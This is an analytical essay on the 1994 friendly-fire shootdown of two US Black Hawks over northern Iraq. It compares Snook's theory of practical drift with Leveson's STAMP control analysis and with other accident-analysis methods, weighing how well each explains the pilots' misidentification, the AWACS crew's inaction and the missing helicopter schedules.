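A faulty transponder could explain only why the F-15 pilots got no steady friendly reply, not why they mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, why nobody aboard the AWACS stopped them, or why their schedule listed no helicopters. Snook, himself a victim of friendly fire, built *Friendly Fire* (2000) around the last three questions. He treated the pilots' mistake as a problem of individual perception, the AWACS crew's failure to intervene as one of group behavior, and the gap in the schedule as one of organization. He then proposed that a single process, practical drift, connected them.

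Snook concluded that the accident happened with "everyone behaving just the way we would expect them to behave". This means that most competent people with the same training, information and pressures would probably have done much the same. It doesn't mean that everyone performed well, since people can behave predictably and still do their jobs badly. The evidence supports Snook's conclusion better for some of those involved than for others.

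### Why the pilots saw Hinds

The lead pilot had a poor view of the helicopters. He testified that he got "three quick interrupted glances of less than 1.25 seconds each" while keeping his wing tips clear of the mountains, making a radio call and pulling out his booklet of silhouettes. The Black Hawks' dark green paint blended into the valley. When a view is this ambiguous, expectations shape much of what people think they see, and the pilots did not expect friendly helicopters.

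Rafferty, Stanton and Walker (2009), in *Fratricide*, traced how that expectation grew. They use the term "schema" for a general mental picture that guides what a person looks for and how they interpret it. The pilots knew that a Black Hawk might fly at some point that day. But according to the Airspace Control Order, nobody would enter the no-fly zone before their sweep, and neither the flowsheet nor the briefing contradicted it. The Airborne Command Element had no updates for them. Then the AWACS crew answered "clean there", and the IFF queries drew almost no response. By the time the lead pilot looked out of his cockpit, only strong contrary evidence would have changed his mind. He had already received some contrary evidence, a one-second friendly IFF reply, but attributed it to his equipment.

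These cues were less independent than they must have seemed. The flowsheet and the briefing both left out the helicopters because the Air Force's planners had no usable details of Army flights. A pilot who checked one against the other would have found that they agreed, but that agreement was little evidence that no Army helicopters were in the area.

Training had not prepared the pilots for what they saw. Their wing had recently moved between bases in Germany, which disrupted its aircraft recognition training, and only 5 percent of the slides in the last session before the shootdown showed helicopters. Leveson and colleagues add that the Army had supplied the photographs of its helicopters and had taken them from the ground, an angle from which fighter pilots don't usually see helicopters. None of the Black Hawks in the pictures carried the external fuel tanks that made the real ones look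 like Hinds. The pilots also hadn't been taught that Iraqi Hinds were light brown and tan, which might have helped them tell the helicopters apart.

The best evidence that the mistake was normal comes from a reenactment. The Board had other trained pilots fly similar passes at Black Hawks in F-15s, and they could neither identify the helicopters nor see any of the American flags.

However, the reenactment supports only part of Snook's case. The poor view explains why the lead pilot did not recognise a Black Hawk, but only expectation or desire can explain why he was sure he saw an Iraqi Hind. The test pilots could not tell what they were looking at, while the lead pilot said he could. He also thought the helicopters were Iraqi, although Syria and Turkey, a coalition member, flew Hinds too.

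Snook also allows that the pilots may have wanted to fight. Leveson and colleagues report his argument that the flight offered peacetime pilots a rare chance of combat. That morning they had drawn loaded sidearms, taken off their wedding rings and collected notes promising a reward to anyone who returned a downed pilot. Expecting enemies and wanting to meet them would both push a pilot toward identifying the helicopters as hostile, and we cannot tell from the testimony of men facing possible prosecution which of the two influenced them.

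### "Tally two Hinds" and "Tally two"

The wingman should have independently checked the lead's identification. Both pilots agree that the lead called out two Hinds and asked the wingman to confirm. The lead testified that he took the wingman's reply, "Tally two", as agreement and then told the AWACS he was engaged. But the wingman testified that he spoke after the lead had called "engaged", when the time for identification had passed.

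In the autumn of 1994, a hearing considered whether to charge the wingman with 26 counts of negligent homicide, which depended on the order of these calls. It reached a different conclusion from the Board and from another hearing. The wingman first told investigators that he had identified the helicopters as neither friendly nor hostile, but about six months later he testified that he could identify them as Hinds.

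The wording of the radio calls matters more to Snook's argument than their order. "Tally two" does not specify the type of aircraft, so the lead had to supply the word "Hinds" himself. Fighter pilots keep radio talk to a minimum because they have little attention to spare, and this habit discourages questions such as "Two what?" Leveson and colleagues report Snook's suggestion that expectation filtered what the pilots heard, just as it shaped what they saw.

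Each pilot also relied on the other. The wingman expected Hinds because the lead had said so, and the lead grew more confident because the wingman seemed to agree. The wingman's apparent agreement therefore seemed like a second opinion, although it was based on the lead's own doubtful identification.

Their ranks may have made this worse. The lead was a captain, and the wingman was his squadron commander, who had the only confirmed kill of a Hind in the Gulf War. A captain might reasonably expect him to speak up if something looked wrong. But the wingman had shot down that Hind from beyond visual range without seeing it, and in the air his role was to follow the lead. According to a book by the mother of one of the officers killed, flight instructors have since used the pilots' radio calls as an example of exceptionally bad communication.

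### Why nobody on the AWACS stepped in

Snook begins his explanation of the AWACS crew's behaviour by noting that the crew was not yet a team. As Leveson and colleagues describe, all but one of the controllers had worked over northern Iraq before, but 14 April was their first day working together. The Air Force required two full simulator sessions before a crew deployed. This crew had only one, which some members missed. The session used old maps and rules of engagement, and its list of friendly aircraft did not include Black Hawks. The armed forces were shrinking while taking on more operations, and AWACS crews were short of training and losing people.

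The AWACS crew members had individual experience but few shared habits, including about who should speak up. The surveillance section later said its responsibility stopped at the 36th parallel, which would have left everything inside the no-fly zone to the controllers. The controllers said surveillance had to identify unknown aircraft wherever they were. Air Force regulations supported the controllers, although the threat of court-martial gave both groups a reason to say the job was someone else's. When the F-15s reported an unknown aircraft inside the zone, each group could believe the other was responsible for identifying it.

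More senior people were waiting too. The Airborne Command Element expected the fighter pilots to ask him for guidance, as the rules required, but they never did. Two instructors, known as the "shadow crew", were flying with the new crew. One was taking a break in the galley, and the other was in the rest area, where he read a book and took a nap.

People are less likely to act when others who could act are also present, which social psychologists call "diffusion of responsibility." At least five people aboard had the standing to question the intercept, including the instructors, the Airborne Command Element, the mission crew commander and the senior director. The Air Force had added each post to make the operation safer, but every extra supervisor also gave the controllers a reason to think that someone better placed would notice a problem.

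This explanation fits the attention arrow better than it fits the last two minutes. The surveillance officer had noticed that the helicopters were gone and used the arrow to alert the senior director, but neither of them pursued the problem after the arrow expired. By the last two minutes, the crew had heard a pilot identify two Hinds, and a controller who believed him had no problem to pass on.

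The decision to remove the helicopters' symbol from the screens is one of the clearest examples of ordinary behavior doing harm. At his court-martial, the senior director gave two reasons for it. The symbol no longer matched any signal, so the crew assumed that the helicopters had landed. The AWACS also sent its display live to commanders on the ground, and a symbol in a guessed position would have misled them. Removing it was "the most accurate thing for us to do", he said. This was a reasonable way to keep the commanders' display accurate, but it erased the last reminder of the helicopters about a minute before the F-15s reported a contact.

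### Why Army helicopters stayed outside the system

The Air Tasking Order listed the Black Hawks' times "as required", which makes more sense given how poorly the Army's flight information reached the air staff. Leveson and colleagues found that the Military Coordination Center sent the air staff a weekly helicopter schedule that was too incomplete to plan with. The center's daily situation reports updated the schedule, but they left out complex flight details and came too late for the next day's order. There was also no procedure for getting those reports to the air staff.

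An official had once coordinated between the Military Coordination Center and the air component. The task force abolished the post after the operation's mission changed in September 1991, without setting up another channel or revising the operations plan. Nobody from the center worked with the air staff on scheduling. The air staff held a weekly scheduling meeting, but the helicopter unit had not sent anyone for three or four months.

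Rafferty and colleagues scored how much each person or office contributed to communication in the events around the shootdown. The average score was 1.09. The air component headquarters scored highest, at 3.5, and the Military Coordination Center scored 0.5. The joint operations center, which passed messages between the Army and the Air Force, tied for the lowest score, at 0.17. This fits Snook's picture of two services that barely talked. But the scores come from accounts of one accident, and there are no scores from an ordinary day to show whether they were unusually low.

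Each service had organized itself sensibly for its own work, the Air Force around a fixed schedule and the Army crews around whatever came up that day. The more two units specialize like this, the more effort it takes to coordinate them, but the task force had removed the person who coordinated these two.

The general in command understandably did not know that the connection was missing. He often rode in the Black Hawks as a passenger, and the AWACS seemed to follow them well. He also flew F-16s, and the briefings he attended with their pilots included the Black Hawks' flights, so he assumed that every squadron got the same information. But the head of that F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get it because his jets sometimes flew low enough to meet a helicopter. The F-15 squadron had no such missions and had not asked for it. The F-16 squadron head's initiative protected his own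 pilots, but it also accidentally kept the general, who had the authority to fix the problem, from noticing it.

### Practical drift

Snook defines practical drift as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". His theory describes a cycle of four states, which differ in coupling, or how much units depend on each other at a given moment, and in whether written rules or the practical demands of the task guide people's actions. Two units are tightly coupled if a mistake by one immediately endangers the other, and loosely coupled if each can act independently for a while.

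| State | Coupling | Guide to action | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | Tight | Rules | Planners imagine the worst case, in which every unit depends on the others, and write rules to suit it |
| Engineered | Loose | Rules | People follow the rules, but on ordinary days the units hardly need each other and many steps seem pointless |
| Applied | Loose | Task | People work out shortcuts that suit ordinary days, and every day without trouble confirms them |
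| Failed | Tight | Task | A rare event makes the units depend on each other while each is still following its own shortcuts |

*Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) explains why some of these states last longer than others. A state is stable when the way people act suits how much they depend on each other. The designed state is stable on paper, where everyone depends on each other and follows the rules. The engineered state is unstable because people have to choose between following every rule and getting the day's work done. The applied state is stable and can last for years. It also looks efficient, which makes it hard to notice that the safeguards have stopped working.

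People who have quietly changed their own routine still tend to assume that everyone else follows the written one. The cycle reaches the failed state when an emergency comes and they rely on rules that others have also stopped following. Afterwards the organization usually writes stricter rules, which fit ordinary days even less well than the old ones, and the cycle starts again.

In the designed state, planners wanted one controller to know about every aircraft inside the no-fly zone, so an aircraft crossing the border had to pass from the enroute controller to the zone controller. But the Black Hawks usually flew only a few miles past the border, to Zakhu. In the engineered state, a controller following the rule would have handed them over on the way in and taken them back soon after on the way out. Leveson and colleagues infer that AWACS crews probably found this inefficient and began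 keeping the helicopters with the enroute controller throughout.

That was the applied state. It worked while the helicopters stayed near the border, and it spread. The Black Hawk pilots stayed on the enroute frequency, and a briefing presented this to the general in command as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' newer radios. On 14 April the helicopters flew on toward Irbil as the F-15s came in to search the same airspace. The helicopters' safety now depended on the zone controller knowing about them, but nobody had told him.

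The example fits the theory well, but not perfectly. According to Leveson and colleagues, nobody had written a handover procedure for helicopters, so crews adapted a general rule designed with jets in mind. This was partly drift from a rule and partly improvisation where no suitable rule existed. The distinction matters for prevention because returning to the written rule would not have given crews a procedure for helicopters.

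Black Hawks had often flown as far into the no-fly zone during the previous three years. If a deep flight were enough to cause the failure, the accident should have happened much earlier. The shootdown also required fighters arriving at the wrong moment, mountains that hid the helicopters from the AWACS, and a new crew. Drift can explain why the protection was missing, but when the accident happened depended a good deal on chance.

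The word "drift" is debatable. According to the contents list on the bookseller Fishpond's page, Snook's last chapter has a section called "On Practical Drift: Or Is It Sailing?" "Sailing" fits in that the AWACS crews and the helicopter pilots had chosen their routines for practical reasons, but "drift" fits in that they had not chosen, or even seen, the overall result.

### The broken console and other objections

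Snook also attributed the missing handover to the broken console, which had displaced the enroute controller from his usual seat beside the zone controller and interfered with communication between the two. Leveson and colleagues reject this explanation because enroute controllers normally kept control of the helicopters even when they sat in their usual seats.

Leveson and colleagues are right about the handover. Their objection is weaker against the more modest claim that the new seating deprived the zone controller of a chance to overhear something. In his usual seat, the enroute controller would have answered the Black Hawks' departure call from Zakhu right next to the zone controller, who might have remembered it when the F-15s reported a low, slow contact 28 minutes later. Leveson and colleagues accept that the two probably talked more when they sat together, but point out that nothing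 guaranteed they would have talked on this occasion. Even if they had, the enroute controller thought the helicopters were still near the border, so he might have said that the contact was not them.

Still, even a doubtful question like "Isn't Eagle Flight up there somewhere?" could have led to a call to the fighters, so the seating may have removed a last chance to catch the mistake. But the seating does not explain why the zone controller had to rely on overhearing. Practical drift explains this reliance much better, so the objection weakens one of Snook's causal claims but not his broader theory.

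In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin (2025) called Snook's causal analysis "hopeless" and said that Leveson shared his view. For the detailed case, he pointed to *Two Causal Analyses of the Black Hawk Shootdown during Operation Provide Comfort* (Ladkin and Stuphorn, 2004), which used Why-Because Analysis. This method counts one event as a cause of another only if the second would not have happened without the first. That is a stricter standard than showing that a factor fits a known pattern of human behavior, and much of Snook's account, including the diffusion of responsibility, would be hard to support under it. Nobody can show, for example, that the AWACS crew would have spoken up if it had had fewer supervisors. But Ladkin and Stuphorn started from the executive summary of the Board's report,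 which gave them limited evidence for judging explanations that depend on years of routine.

Ladkin also complains that drift is really the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's idea and that Snook used it without credit. Rasmussen had observed that people in complex systems almost always adjust their tasks to make them easier, or sometimes just possible, and so move toward the limits of safe operation. The resemblance is close, but the Rasmussen paper Ladkin cites dates from 1997, a year after Snook's Harvard dissertation on the shootdown. Snook's cycle also adds to the idea of a limit by describing a shortcut that is safe on most days and becomes dangerous when two units suddenly depend on each other.

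### "A normal accident in a highly reliable organization"

Snook's summary of the shootdown joins two theories that are usually opposed. One is normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Such accidents are "normal" because they result from how the system works, even if they are rare.

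High reliability theory came from researchers who asked why some organizations that do dangerous work, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers, had so few accidents. They credited backup people and equipment, constant training, a shared concern for safety, and a willingness to let the person closest to a problem deal with it. On this view, a well-run organization can keep even a very dangerous system safe.

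Snook's phrase implies that what makes an organization reliable can also create the conditions for accidents. Having backup posts reassured the AWACS controllers that others were watching, and each month without an accident made the local shortcuts look more trustworthy. The operation also did not fit neatly into Perrow's picture of a tightly coupled system, because on most days the Army and the Air Force hardly affected each other. They became tightly coupled only for the few minutes when F-15s and Black Hawks were in the same valley. Snook's cycle improves on Perrow's picture because it allows coupling to change over time.

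The description "highly reliable" is harder to defend. It fits the operation's record of more than 1,000 days without a major accident better than it fits the operation's practices. The AWACS crew had missed half of its required simulator training, and the instructors were resting during the mission. Close calls and lapses of flight discipline had become so frequent that commanders held a safety meeting about them a week before the shootdown. The record alone doesn't show whether the operation had avoided accidents because it was well run or because it was lucky.

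### Can anyone recognize drift before an accident?

*Drift Into Failure by Sidney Dekker*, a set of notes on the safety researcher's book, describes drift as something that people construct in retrospect or apply from outside. In this view, people inside the system are adapting to whatever has just happened, and only a later observer can see where those adaptations led.

Bisbey found no direct empirical studies of practical drift as of 2014, and everything known about it came from looking back at accidents. She proposed a model in which a poor fit between rules and daily work leads teams into harmful violations. The damage depends on how well team members share an understanding of their task, stay aware of what is happening and coordinate. All of these factors could in principle be measured before anything goes wrong, but she left the model's propositions for others to test.

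Even so, several warning signs were visible before 14 April. In October 1993, helicopter pilots complained that fighters were locking their radars onto Black Hawks too often and said they urgently needed a way to talk to the jets. According to Leveson and colleagues, nothing changed until the Army's helicopters got new radios after the shootdown. The helicopter unit had also stopped coming to the weekly scheduling meeting, which anyone keeping attendance could have noticed. On the morning of 14 April, every H over Iraq on the senior director's screen was a sign that the helicopters were still using the wrong code.

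Hindsight makes these signs look more obvious than they were. If Rasmussen was right that people almost always depart from the rules, an inspector comparing practice with procedure would find departures everywhere, most of them harmless. A more useful warning sign would be a departure from a rule that others still rely on, such as the helicopters' exemption from waiting for the fighter sweep. The exemption was official policy and caused the Army no problems, but the F-15 pilots still believed that any aircraft they met on the way in could not be friendly.

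## What does Leveson's control analysis explain?

Snook's idea of practical drift describes how Army and Air Force crews came to work by different rules. Nancy Leveson asked who was supposed to keep them working by the same rules, and why that failed. Her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as something people have to keep controlling. In STAMP, an accident means that this control was inadequate, whether or not a part broke.

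### Controllers, feedback and safety constraints

In STAMP, a controller is any person, group or device that directs something else, such as a pilot directing an aircraft or a headquarters directing its squadrons. Controllers use control actions, such as steering movements, orders or written rules, and learn what happened through feedback. They choose actions using a process model, which is a picture of the present state of whatever they control. For a person, this is a mental model. A controller with a wrong process model can follow every procedure correctly and still cause an accident.

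Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, illustrate this with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs produced a spurious signal when they unfolded during descent. The software engineers had understood this signal to mean touchdown, so their program registered a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both worked as designed, but together they violated the safety constraint (a condition the system must keep true) that the engines must run until the craft reaches the surface.

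The main constraint over northern Iraq was that nobody should fire at a friendly aircraft. To apply STAMP, an analyst draws the hierarchy of controllers responsible for the constraint and lists what each level had to ensure. The analyst then works upward from the equipment, checking each level for missing or unsafe control actions. The causes may include a bad procedure, a wrong process model, poor coordination, misleading feedback or a delay. Leveson points out that the delay on 14 April was unusual because it was on the controllers' side. The F-15 pilots fired before the Airborne Command Element, the officer who could have stopped them, had decided what to order.

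### From the Joint Chiefs to the cockpit

In *A Friendly Fire Accident*, Leveson sets out constraints for every level of command. One is that fighter pilots must know about every friendly aircraft in the no-fly zone, and meeting it depends on the whole hierarchy.

| Level | What it had to do | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| President and defense secretary, Joint Chiefs, US Commander in Chief, Europe | Set up a command structure that could prevent friendly fire, and see that plans kept up with the mission | The European command ordered a revised plan in 1991, but the Board found no evidence that the task force ever finished one |
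| Combined Task Force | Make someone responsible for coordinating flights, and check that information got through | Nobody had the job of passing Army flight details to the air staff |
| Air component and Military Coordination Center | Give pilots and controllers accurate schedules | The air staff did not ask for timely details, and the Army had no procedure for getting them there |
| Mission Director and Airborne Command Element | Pass on late changes and help identify unknown aircraft | Neither had the helicopters' plan for the day |
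| AWACS crew | Track every aircraft and tell fighters about any that were missing from the flowsheet | The crew lost track of the helicopters and never mentioned them |
| F-15 pilots | Know who was in the no-fly zone before firing | They relied on documents and radio calls that left the helicopters out |

The Army's need for flexibility explains why most helicopter flights were hard to schedule, but not what happened to this one. The staff had more information about this flight than usual, and had it earlier. On 8 April, the Military Coordination Center's weekly schedule showed a flight of two helicopters for the 14th, and it did reach the air component. On 12 April, the center's commander asked permission to fly beyond the security zone to Irbil and the nearby town of Salah ad Din. The operation's commanding general approved the request the next day.

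Late that afternoon, the center contacted the joint operations center at Incirlik to activate the flight, asking for a takeoff at 09:20 Iraqi time and a border crossing at 10:25. An updated schedule with both destinations arrived that evening. The helicopters took off at 09:22 the next morning and, by the Board's timeline, crossed at 10:21. So the night before the shootdown, an office on the same base as the F-15 pilots knew where the Black Hawks were going and, to within four minutes, when they would enter Iraq.

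The duty officers there routinely sent such times to Turkish controllers for approval. But nobody gave the times to the Mission Director, the Airborne Command Element, or the air component's schedulers, who could have added them to the next morning's sheet of late changes. In Leveson's description, the information went up from the Military Coordination Center to the task force staff, but not across or down to the air component. The air component normally decided who flew and when, so its channels existed mainly to send information out.

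After that, each level below passed on information that omitted the helicopters. Leveson lists nine points at which the F-15 pilots received this information or had no reason to doubt it. These included the flowsheet, the briefing, the handwritten sheet of late changes, and a radio call to the Mission Director just after engine start. When the pilots reported on station at 11:20, the AWACS crew would usually have described the aircraft in the area, but it told them nothing. Leveson suggests that the pilots may have "believed what they were told".

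Leveson's explanation is simpler than a chain of perceptual errors, and it explains well why the pilots believed there were no friendly helicopters in the area. It doesn't explain everything they did, because a pilot who is sure that a helicopter isn't American still has to establish that it is Iraqi and hostile, and to report the intercept.

The constraint could still have been restored that morning, because the enroute controller had spoken to the Black Hawk pilots. There may have been another chance before takeoff. Piper, the mother of one of the officers killed, wrote in her book that the mission crew commander had the helicopters' call signs and IFF details in the margin of his flowsheet but left them out of the crew's briefing. Leveson found this in no other account, so it is less certain than the rest.

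### Five beliefs about two helicopters

By the time the F-15s entered the no-fly zone, the key people had incompatible process models of the airspace. The Black Hawk pilots apparently thought the AWACS crew was following them and understood the code names for their route. The enroute controller thought the helicopters were near the border, while the Airborne Command Element assumed they had landed in the security zone. The zone controller had never talked to the Black Hawk pilots, and the F-15 pilots thought no friendly aircraft had gone in ahead of them.

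Almost any exchange between two of these people could have exposed the mismatch, but none of them had a reason to start one, because each person's picture was consistent with what that person had heard. Dulac and colleagues stress that STAMP requires no theory of how the mind works at this point. The analyst only has to establish what information a controller needed and whether it arrived. That makes STAMP easier to apply than Snook's psychology, but leaves it unable to explain why one person notices a discrepancy and another doesn't.

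These beliefs rested on a general view that Army helicopters weren't really part of the air operation. The Airborne Command Element testified that "only as a courtesy does the AWACS track Eagle Flight". One of the permanent instructors called the helicopters' work "some kind of a squirrely mission". Another controller testified that the same instructor had briefed the crew on arrival that the helicopters were there, "but don't pay any attention to them". The instructors' job was to teach new crews how things were really done, and in this case their teaching contributed to the problem.

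The Airborne Command Element, the officer with the authority to stop the attack, had two further gaps in his process model. He could not read the radar display that might have shown him the helicopters, and testified, "I have no idea what those little blips mean." He also misunderstood the lead pilot's call of "engaged," which announced the attack. He said he had taken it to mean that the fighters were going down for a visual check.

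Most of this evidence comes from hearings and trials where claiming an honest mistake was a useful defense. The enroute controller's account has some independent support, because he did not know which town "Lima" was and the crew had dropped the symbol. Nobody can check what the others believed at 11:20.

### Why did the crew drop the symbol?

The senior director's explanation for removing the helicopters' symbol is easier to understand as a conflict between two safety constraints, both of which Leveson lists among the AWACS crew's duties. The crew had to track every aircraft in the no-fly zone and give commanders on the ground an accurate picture through a live data link. While the helicopters were visible, one symbol satisfied both constraints. Once they were behind the mountains, the moving symbol still showed that they existed, but at a calculated position that might be miles off.

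The senior director said the crew had worried about sending this false position to the commanders. He also rejected suspending the track, because "we wouldn't know for sure if that is where he landed". The position was uncertain, but the blank screen the crew left was also a false picture, since it gave the Mission Director, who depended on the link, no sign of any helicopters in Iraq. The commanders needed to know that two helicopters were somewhere near their last known position.

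Accounts differ on whether the crew had a better option. Piper quotes an instruction in an AWACS operations manual for crews to record the coordinates of helicopters in Iraq every two minutes in a special log, because radar contact often failed and the symbol could be suspended. Snook wrote that there were no procedures for losing contact with a helicopter. Leveson reports both accounts without settling the question, and the public parts of the Board's report contain nothing about such a log. If Piper is right, the Air Force had anticipated this situation, the crew either did not know the procedure or did not use it, and the senior director's dilemma was avoidable.

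### What the general could see from his seat

The general in command got feedback from two sources, his rides in the Black Hawks and the briefings he attended as an F-16 pilot. These gave him more direct contact with the operation than most commanders would have had, but they misled him.

As a passenger, he heard the helicopter crews report their route in code names and heard nothing to suggest that the AWACS crew was ignoring them. He testified that he had flown with them "dozens of times" and that tracking the helicopters was normal procedure. He believed that every AWACS crew used the code names. But a controller can acknowledge a message without understanding it. After the shootdown, the enroute controller looked for the card that explained the code names and eventually found it in the surveillance section. At the senior director's court-martial, the defense could not find any crew member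 at the AWACS home base in Oklahoma who could testify to having used the names.

The F-16 briefings also misled the general, because they didn't show that the Black Hawks' times came from a private arrangement. F-16 staff officers had asked the joint operations center for the times and collected them from a mail point on the base. The F-15 squadron, across the street, had not done this, but the general assumed that its pilots had the times too.

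He had also approved the trip to Irbil. With this picture of the system, he had no reason to ask whether the F-15 pilots knew about the trip. In STAMP terms, he was getting feedback only from places where the control seemed to work or where someone had fixed it. More rides and more F-16 briefings would have made him more confident but no better informed. This is probably Leveson's most useful finding for anyone who runs a large organization, because commanders who suspect that reports from below are too optimistic are usually told to go and see for themselves.

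### When one part changes and the others do not

Leveson calls it "asynchronous evolution" when one part of a system changes without matching changes in the parts that depend on it. Dulac and colleagues give the example of a contaminated water supply in Walkerton, Ontario, which made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The province had closed a government laboratory that tested water and left the work to private companies, but it had not required them to report contamination to the responsible ministries, so the officials who needed the results no longer got them.

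The clearest example over Iraq is the Black Hawks' "wrong" Mode I code. For a time, all aircraft used a single code everywhere. About two years before the shootdown, someone on the air staff decided that aircraft should switch to a second code inside the no-fly zone. Nobody could later remember exactly how or why. The planners announced the change in the daily Air Tasking Order, which existed in two versions. Messengers carried one to the units at Incirlik, and a communications center sent the other electronically to the Army crews at Diyarbakir. The two versions were identical except that the Army's omitted the second code.

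The Black Hawk pilots were following their orders when they kept code 42. Snook reports this, but his theory of drift doesn't fit it well. Drift happens when practice moves away from a fixed rule. Here the Air Force changed the rule, and the Army crews kept to their old practice. The remedy is also different, because inspectors who compared the Army crews with their own written orders would have found nothing wrong. Before changing the code, somebody had to ask who else relied on the old one and how they would hear about the new one.

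The two versions don't explain why the error lasted. AWACS controllers acknowledged that the helicopters had been using the wrong code for months. Witnesses at the senior director's court-martial offered several excuses for not telling the pilots, including the habit of keeping radio calls short and pilots' dislike of being told what to do. Leveson reasonably rejects these excuses, because the controllers had months to pass the message by some means other than the radio.

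The same problem developed more slowly with the operations plan. The Airspace Control Order still largely followed a plan of September 1991, written for an earlier form of the mission. By 1994, key staff either did not know this plan existed or thought it too old to apply. Some coordination between the helicopters and the air staff evidently continued informally after the official post disappeared, because the Board found that the last person actively doing this work left in January 1994. The Army's new liaison officer arrived in April and was still learning how the helicopter unit fitted into the operation.

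Asynchronous evolution describes more of the case than drift does, but analysts can't use it to identify which mismatches are dangerous. The Mode I code mismatch is Leveson's neatest example, yet an Air Force review concluded that the F-15s should have displayed the helicopters' replies despite it. The mismatch between the two services' radios probably did more harm, though both are the same kind of flaw in STAMP.

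### Overlapping responsibility

Dulac and colleagues cite Jacques Leplat's suggestion that accidents are most likely where two controllers share a process or where their areas meet. Each may think the other is taking the necessary action, or their actions may conflict. Several such overlaps and boundaries affected the Black Hawks. They flew near the line between the enroute controller's area and the zone controller's, and they answered to the Army for their missions and to the Air Force for their movements. When they became an unidentified contact, they were also on the boundary between the responsibilities of the AWACS surveillance section and those of the weapons section, which included the controllers.

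The dispute between those two sections over who had to identify unknown aircraft was only part of the confusion. The mission crew commander testified that nobody had the specific job of watching helicopters in the no-fly zone, and that his crew thought its orders did not cover them. The enroute controller said the handover procedure applied only to fighters. The zone controller had qualified two months earlier and had never done that job before. Air Force guidance at the time suggested putting the least experienced controller in that seat, and none of the reports on the accident explains why.

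Snook blamed much of the poor coordination on the crew never having trained together. Leveson finds this unconvincing, because experienced controllers and even the permanent instructors were just as unsure who was responsible for helicopters. She places the fault in the guidance from the level above. Her explanation of the tracking is more convincing, since a close-knit crew that had learned the same local habits would probably have left the helicopters with the enroute controller too. Snook's explanation still has some force for the last minutes, when a crew whose members knew each other better might have been quicker to ask whose helicopters these were.

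### Do other methods reach the same explanation?

Researchers have applied at least five formal methods to this shootdown, so it is a good case for testing whether different analysts get nearly the same answer, as they would if they were measuring a length.

Ladkin and Stuphorn compared their Why-Because Analysis with Snook's own causal analysis. Their reasoning is easier to check than Leveson's because their method applies a strict test to each causal link, but starting from the Board's executive summary limited the scope of their analysis. Leveson notes, for example, that only Piper reported the official decision to keep the Black Hawks on the enroute frequency as a safety measure. Because the Board's report omits this decision, a causal graph built from its summary would show helicopter crews on the wrong frequency but not that their superiors had approved it.

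Ladkin (2005), in *Checking and Comparison of WB-Graphs*, provides some evidence on how closely two users of Why-Because Analysis agree. He compared the first attempts of two sets of students who had analyzed the same newspaper article about an American bomb that killed American soldiers in Afghanistan. One graph had 18 causes and events, the other had 19, and 12 were obviously the same in both. Ladkin then standardized the wording, merged duplicates and removed items that appeared in only one graph because its makers had traced the causes further back. This left the graphs almost identical, with two differences. Ladkin thought both graphs had the causal link wrong in one of those two places.

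He took this as evidence that the method is objective. The result is encouraging, especially for beginners, but the test was easy. The students all had the same short text, and the final match depended on removing many of their disagreements about where to stop. The analysts of the 1994 shootdown, by contrast, had to choose from a 21-volume report, several trials and conflicting testimony.

Blane, Rafferty and Stanton (2012), in *Human Factors Analysis of Accidents in System of Systems*, compared four methods on the shootdown itself:

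- AcciMaps are diagrams that link decisions and events across levels, from government down to the physical accident.
- HFACS, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, sorts errors and the conditions behind them into standard categories.
- STAMP looks for inadequate control at each level.
- EAST, Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork, maps the tasks people were doing, who communicated with whom, and what information they used.

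They judged the four against eleven criteria and concluded that EAST appeared to perform best. That conclusion is about usefulness and doesn't show that EAST explains more accurately why the helicopters were shot down. Stanton helped develop EAST, so it would be good for people with no stake in it to repeat the comparison. The original comparison left open which methods can help before an accident as well as after one.

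In a wider comparison, *Systems-based accident analysis methods* (2012), separate analysts applied AcciMaps, HFACS and STAMP to a single case. It found that all three methods treat accidents as arising from whole systems but prescribe very different analyses.

Accounts of the 1994 shootdown largely agree on what happened: the Army's schedule did not reach the F-15 pilots, the AWACS crew did not warn them, and the pilots misidentified the helicopters. The accounts disagree about which facts explain the others, as Snook and Leveson do over the broken console and the crew's training. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the analysts weren't independent. Leveson relied heavily on Snook, Piper, the GAO and the Board, and Ladkin and Stuphorn relied on the Board.

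### Does STAMP find too much?

Leveson found inadequate control at every level she examined in detail. She adds that nearly every type of causal factor in her classification appears in this accident, and that this is normal. A skeptic could reply that a method that nearly always finds nearly every type of factor can't be used to distinguish a dangerous organization from a safe one. The same search would probably have found many faults on any of the 1,109 days before the shootdown, when the operation had no such accident.

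Part of her answer is that finding such faults is worthwhile even when they did no harm. She concedes that the crew might have acted no differently if the instructors had been at their posts, since much of what it did wrong was established practice. She still includes the instructors, and explains in a footnote that investigators can use an accident as an opportunity for a safety audit. That is sensible, but her list therefore mixes causes of these 26 deaths with weaknesses that might cause others. Readers who want to know why the helicopters were shot down have to separate the two themselves. A Why-Because graph would include the sleeping instructor only if the analyst could argue that the shootdown would not have happened with him awake.

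Every method of accident analysis faces the problem of where to stop looking for causes. Ladkin acknowledges that Why-Because Analysis has no stopping rule and that the field had not agreed on one. He says the most notorious habit is stopping at pilot error. Leveson goes much further up. Her hierarchy begins above the Joint Chiefs, and she makes the European command responsible for making sure plans kept up with the mission. But her detailed analysis ends at the task force, and she doesn't explain why nobody in the European command noticed, for more than two years, that the revised plan it had ordered was missing.

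The F-16 squadrons offer a rough check on how much the faults at the top explain. They worked under the same task force as the F-15 pilots and also had no official channel for helicopter schedules, but their staff officers got the information anyway. The missing channel therefore made the F-15 pilots' ignorance likely but not inevitable. Leveson's account can accommodate this, because she argues that local fixes had hidden the weakness of higher-level control for three years. But comparing the squadrons, rather than identifying another inadequate control, shows how much depended on those fixes.

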